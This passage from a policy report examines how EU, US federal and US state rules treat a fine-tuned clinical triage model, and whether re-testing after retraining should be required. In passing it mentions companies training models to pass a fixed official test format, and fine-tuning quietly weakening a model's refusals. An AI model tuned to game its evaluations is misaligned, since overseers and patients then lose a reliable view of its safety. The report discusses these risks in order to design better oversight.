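The company will want to retrain its model as it collects more dialogues. If a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", its provider needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose.

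Adding a feature that recommends drug doses would almost certainly qualify. It is less clear whether routine retraining would. CERRE describes a hiring tool that a company retrains on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly change how the tool treats different groups. In another example, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. In both cases, the answer depends largely on whether the provider declared the change in advance.

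Providers therefore have some control over how often they must repeat the assessment. A broad plan might cover "retraining on new dialogues of the same kind", and a narrow one only corrections to on-screen text. The broad plan would be risky if it described only the data, because retraining on the same data with a different random seed can change how safe the model is. A good plan would also state which tests each new version must pass.

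Even a well-planned update to one system can cause problems in another. In CERRE's hospital example, one vendor's system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another vendor's system uses the score to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The first vendor recalibrates its model on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update follows the declared plan, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may miss deteriorating patients even though it hasn't changed. Each system could pass its own vendor's tests while the two work less well together. The hospital is best placed to notice this, but it has no general duty to test the whole chain before accepting the update.

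### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

None of the high-risk testing duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products under Annex I. In July 2026 the EU postponed both dates through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It cited late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

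| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products under Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already on the market | 2 August 2030 |

EU device law already requires the company to have clinical evidence before it sells a diagnostic tool. Clinics will have to wait until 2028 for the AI Act's additional checks on matters such as bias and unpredictable behaviour.

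A company that lawfully sells the first copy of a product before August 2028 can keep selling the same type and model after that date without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Tools for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must still comply by 2030. The exemption is fair to manufacturers who followed the law at the time, but it also gives companies a reason to release products early and then avoid major updates, including those that would make a tool safer.

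The Omnibus also lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system, which the original Act allowed only for the very smallest. Makers of AI medical devices will be able to test them in real conditions before sale, subject to safeguards. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that companies can skip duplicate requirements.

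### Medical devices may leave the main AI rules

The rules for this company could change again before they apply. In December 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which would simplify device law and change how the AI Act covers devices. Device law would become the main framework, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

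The proposal would move devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, each product's own law is supposed to contain equivalent requirements. The Omnibus has already moved machinery to Section B, and the Commission must now add such requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament wanted the same for devices during the Omnibus talks, but the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping both sets of rules, according to MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association.

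*Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the trade association MedTech Europe, argues that the AI Act would make companies prove the same things twice. Its example is software that helps to detect cancer in tissue samples. The software's maker must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor the product after sale, and the association says a separate AI assessment would not add "a single meaningful patient safety check". That claim is too strong, because a clinical study can show that a tool is accurate on average without revealing that it does worse for some groups or that fine-tuning has weakened its refusals. But one assessment could cover all of this if device law explicitly required it.

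The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. The same day, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, and manufacturers save money when fewer are required. The full Parliament is due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026). The reform also needs the Council's agreement, so devices remain under both laws for now.

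### When the US Food and Drug Administration steps in

In the United States, the company's main regulator would be the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also looks first at intended use. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, whether or not it contains a fine-tuned model.

In 2016 Congress excluded software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information about a patient or with general medical knowledge. It must support a health professional, not a patient. And the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

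The FDA somewhat relaxed its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The earlier version treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

The same weights can therefore have a different legal status on each side of the Atlantic.

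| Product | High-risk under the EU AI Act, once the rules apply | Medical device under US law |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts notes for doctors | Usually not | Usually not |
| Suggests diagnoses to doctors | Usually | Often not, if doctors can check the basis |
| Tells patients how urgently they need care | Usually | Usually |

If the tool that suggests diagnoses meets all four conditions, the company can sell it without showing the FDA any test results. This exclusion relies on doctors to catch mistakes, which they often failed to do in the simulation of AI-drafted messages. A language model can also give a convincing explanation for a wrong recommendation, as ChatGPT Health did for the asthma patient. A doctor would probably notice that error, but a convincing explanation doesn't prove that a recommendation is easy to check.

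The tool for patients doesn't qualify for this exclusion. The company would normally have to show the FDA that the tool is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market or, if there is none, apply through a route for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices. Either way, the evidence has to cover the fine-tuned product.

After clearance, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application. That would be impractical for a model retrained every month, so in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve future changes in advance. The company submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will retrain and test each version, and assesses the risks. The company can then release a new version without another application, provided it stays within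 the plan and passes its tests.

For the clinic tool, a plan might allow monthly retraining on new dialogues from English-speaking adults. Extending the tool to children would normally fall outside the plan. The EU's pre-declared changes work in a similar way, so a company selling in both markets could use much of the same testing for both.

### State laws on frontier developers

Three American states have passed laws on the safety of the most advanced models, but none of them applies to this company. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).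 Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. California's threshold is 10²⁶ training operations. Training the example's starting model took 7.2 × 10²³, about 140 times less, and fine-tuning adds almost nothing. Even if the company fine-tuned a much larger open model, California would count it as a frontier developer only if the company's own training reached that threshold.

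The laws would not help the clinics much even if they applied. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. A triage tool that gives wrong advice to one patient at a time poses a different kind of risk, which in the United States is mainly the FDA's responsibility.

### Should re-testing be compulsory?

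Under both systems, a company can fine-tune a model and sell it to clinics without any legal duty to check whether it still refuses harmful requests, if the product falls outside the device rules. The case for closing this gap is that safety drift is too unpredictable to estimate without testing. The company has the weights and the original model, and can test once for all its customers. A clinic would find it much harder to notice weakened refusals, because its staff rarely send harmful requests.

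Cost is the most obvious objection. At the prices quoted earlier, training an 8-billion-weight model on 30 million tokens costs about $12. If an expert who earns $100 an hour spends five minutes on each of 3,000 answers, that costs $25,000, roughly 2,000 times as much. Doing this for a new version every month would take 3,000 hours of expert time a year.

The ratio is striking mainly because training has become so cheap. It is more useful to compare the work of testing with the number of patients who will use the tool. Small firms have a fair complaint, because a test takes the same amount of work however many customers they have. A 250-hour test works out at 15 minutes per clinic for a company that sells to 1,000 clinics and 25 hours per clinic for one that sells to ten. Strict rules could leave the market to a few large vendors, whose products are not necessarily safer.

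Delay can also harm patients. Suppose a tool gives advice that isn't urgent enough in 4% of emergencies and an update would halve that rate. If 500 emergency patients use the tool every week, a six-week test means 60 more patients get bad advice. But if the update instead raised the rate to 12%, releasing it would add 40 cases a week until someone noticed. With these numbers, immediate release does more good than harm on average only if the chance of a bad update is below one in five.

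A quick test can avoid most of this dilemma. Running about 180 different emergencies through each version would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 12%, and an expert could grade the resulting 360 answers in 30 hours. Ruling out small or rare problems takes longer, and these are the problems for which it is hardest to justify delaying an update that fixes a known fault by a few weeks.

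The most serious objection is that a legally required test may not measure the right thing. In the triage experiments described earlier, the rate of missed emergencies depended heavily on the wording and answer format. A regulator who picked either format would give its results undeserved authority, and companies would soon learn to train their models for that format. The EU's postponement supports this objection, since the testing standards were not ready.

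This is a good argument against a single official exam with a pass mark, but a much weaker one against a duty to compare the old and new versions and publish the results. A flawed test can still reveal a sixty-point rise in unsafe answers if a person reads some of the replies. Leaving the choice entirely to companies doesn't produce more valid tests either, as Ontario's purchase of AI scribes showed.

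### Matching the test to the change

Most of these objections are to full re-testing after every change, which few people would defend. Testing could instead depend on how much a change might affect patients. For the company's triage tool, the rule might look like this.

| Change | Test before release |
|---|---|
| Correcting a telephone number in the instructions | Check the affected answers |
| Retraining on more dialogues of the same kind | Run a fixed set of accuracy and safety questions on the old and new versions |
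| Moving to a different starting model | Repeat the full test and check the graders again |
| Adding a language, a patient group or a new purpose | Write new cases for that setting and try the tool with its users |

The case in the second row would come up most often, so the amount of work it requires matters most. Suppose the current version answers 5% of harmful requests and the company wants to be 95% confident that the new one is no more than three percentage points worse. If the true rate hasn't changed, the company needs about 650 requests per version to have an 80% chance of showing that the new version meets this limit. At one minute per reply, grading all 1,300 replies takes about 22 hours. Even a small firm could manage that every month, and software could do part of the grading.

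American and European change plans already allow something close to this for medical devices. Extending these plans to tools that device law doesn't cover, such as AI scribes, would close much of the gap. But companies write their own plans, so a regulator or notified body has to reject those whose tests are too easy. That requires staff who understand both medicine and language models.

Shared resources could reduce the burden further. A Stanford HAI brief recommended that model developers tell customers that safety guardrails may not survive fine-tuning, and that policymakers encourage developers to share tools for restoring them. In the brief's hypothetical example, a company builds a school app without realising that customising the model has removed its protections. A warning would cost developers almost nothing, and they could also share their safety test questions so that a ten-person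 company would not have to write its own. They would have to keep some questions private to stop companies from training on them.

Staged release can expose faults that no prepared test will find. The company could start with five clinics where a nurse reviews every recommendation before the patient sees it, then expand if the results are good. If the tool makes a serious error once in 200 uses, there is a 99% chance of at least one in the first 1,000 uses. This only works if the nurse recognises the error and the company has decided in advance what would make it stop the release. Otherwise the first patients just take the risk earlier than everyone else. Such trials could take place under the EU's new provision for real-world testing of AI medical devices.

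Mukundan and colleagues propose a further condition called a Validity Case. An institution would state exactly what it claims the tool can do, give the evidence, and specify where that evidence stops applying. It would also say in advance what happens if the evidence fails, such as narrowing the permitted use or reconsidering decisions already made. If the company had tested its tool only on English-speaking adults, it could sell the tool for that group while gathering evidence on other patients. This would get useful tools to some patients sooner, but clinics would have to respect the limits, and a busy clinic with one triage tool will be tempted to use it for everyone.
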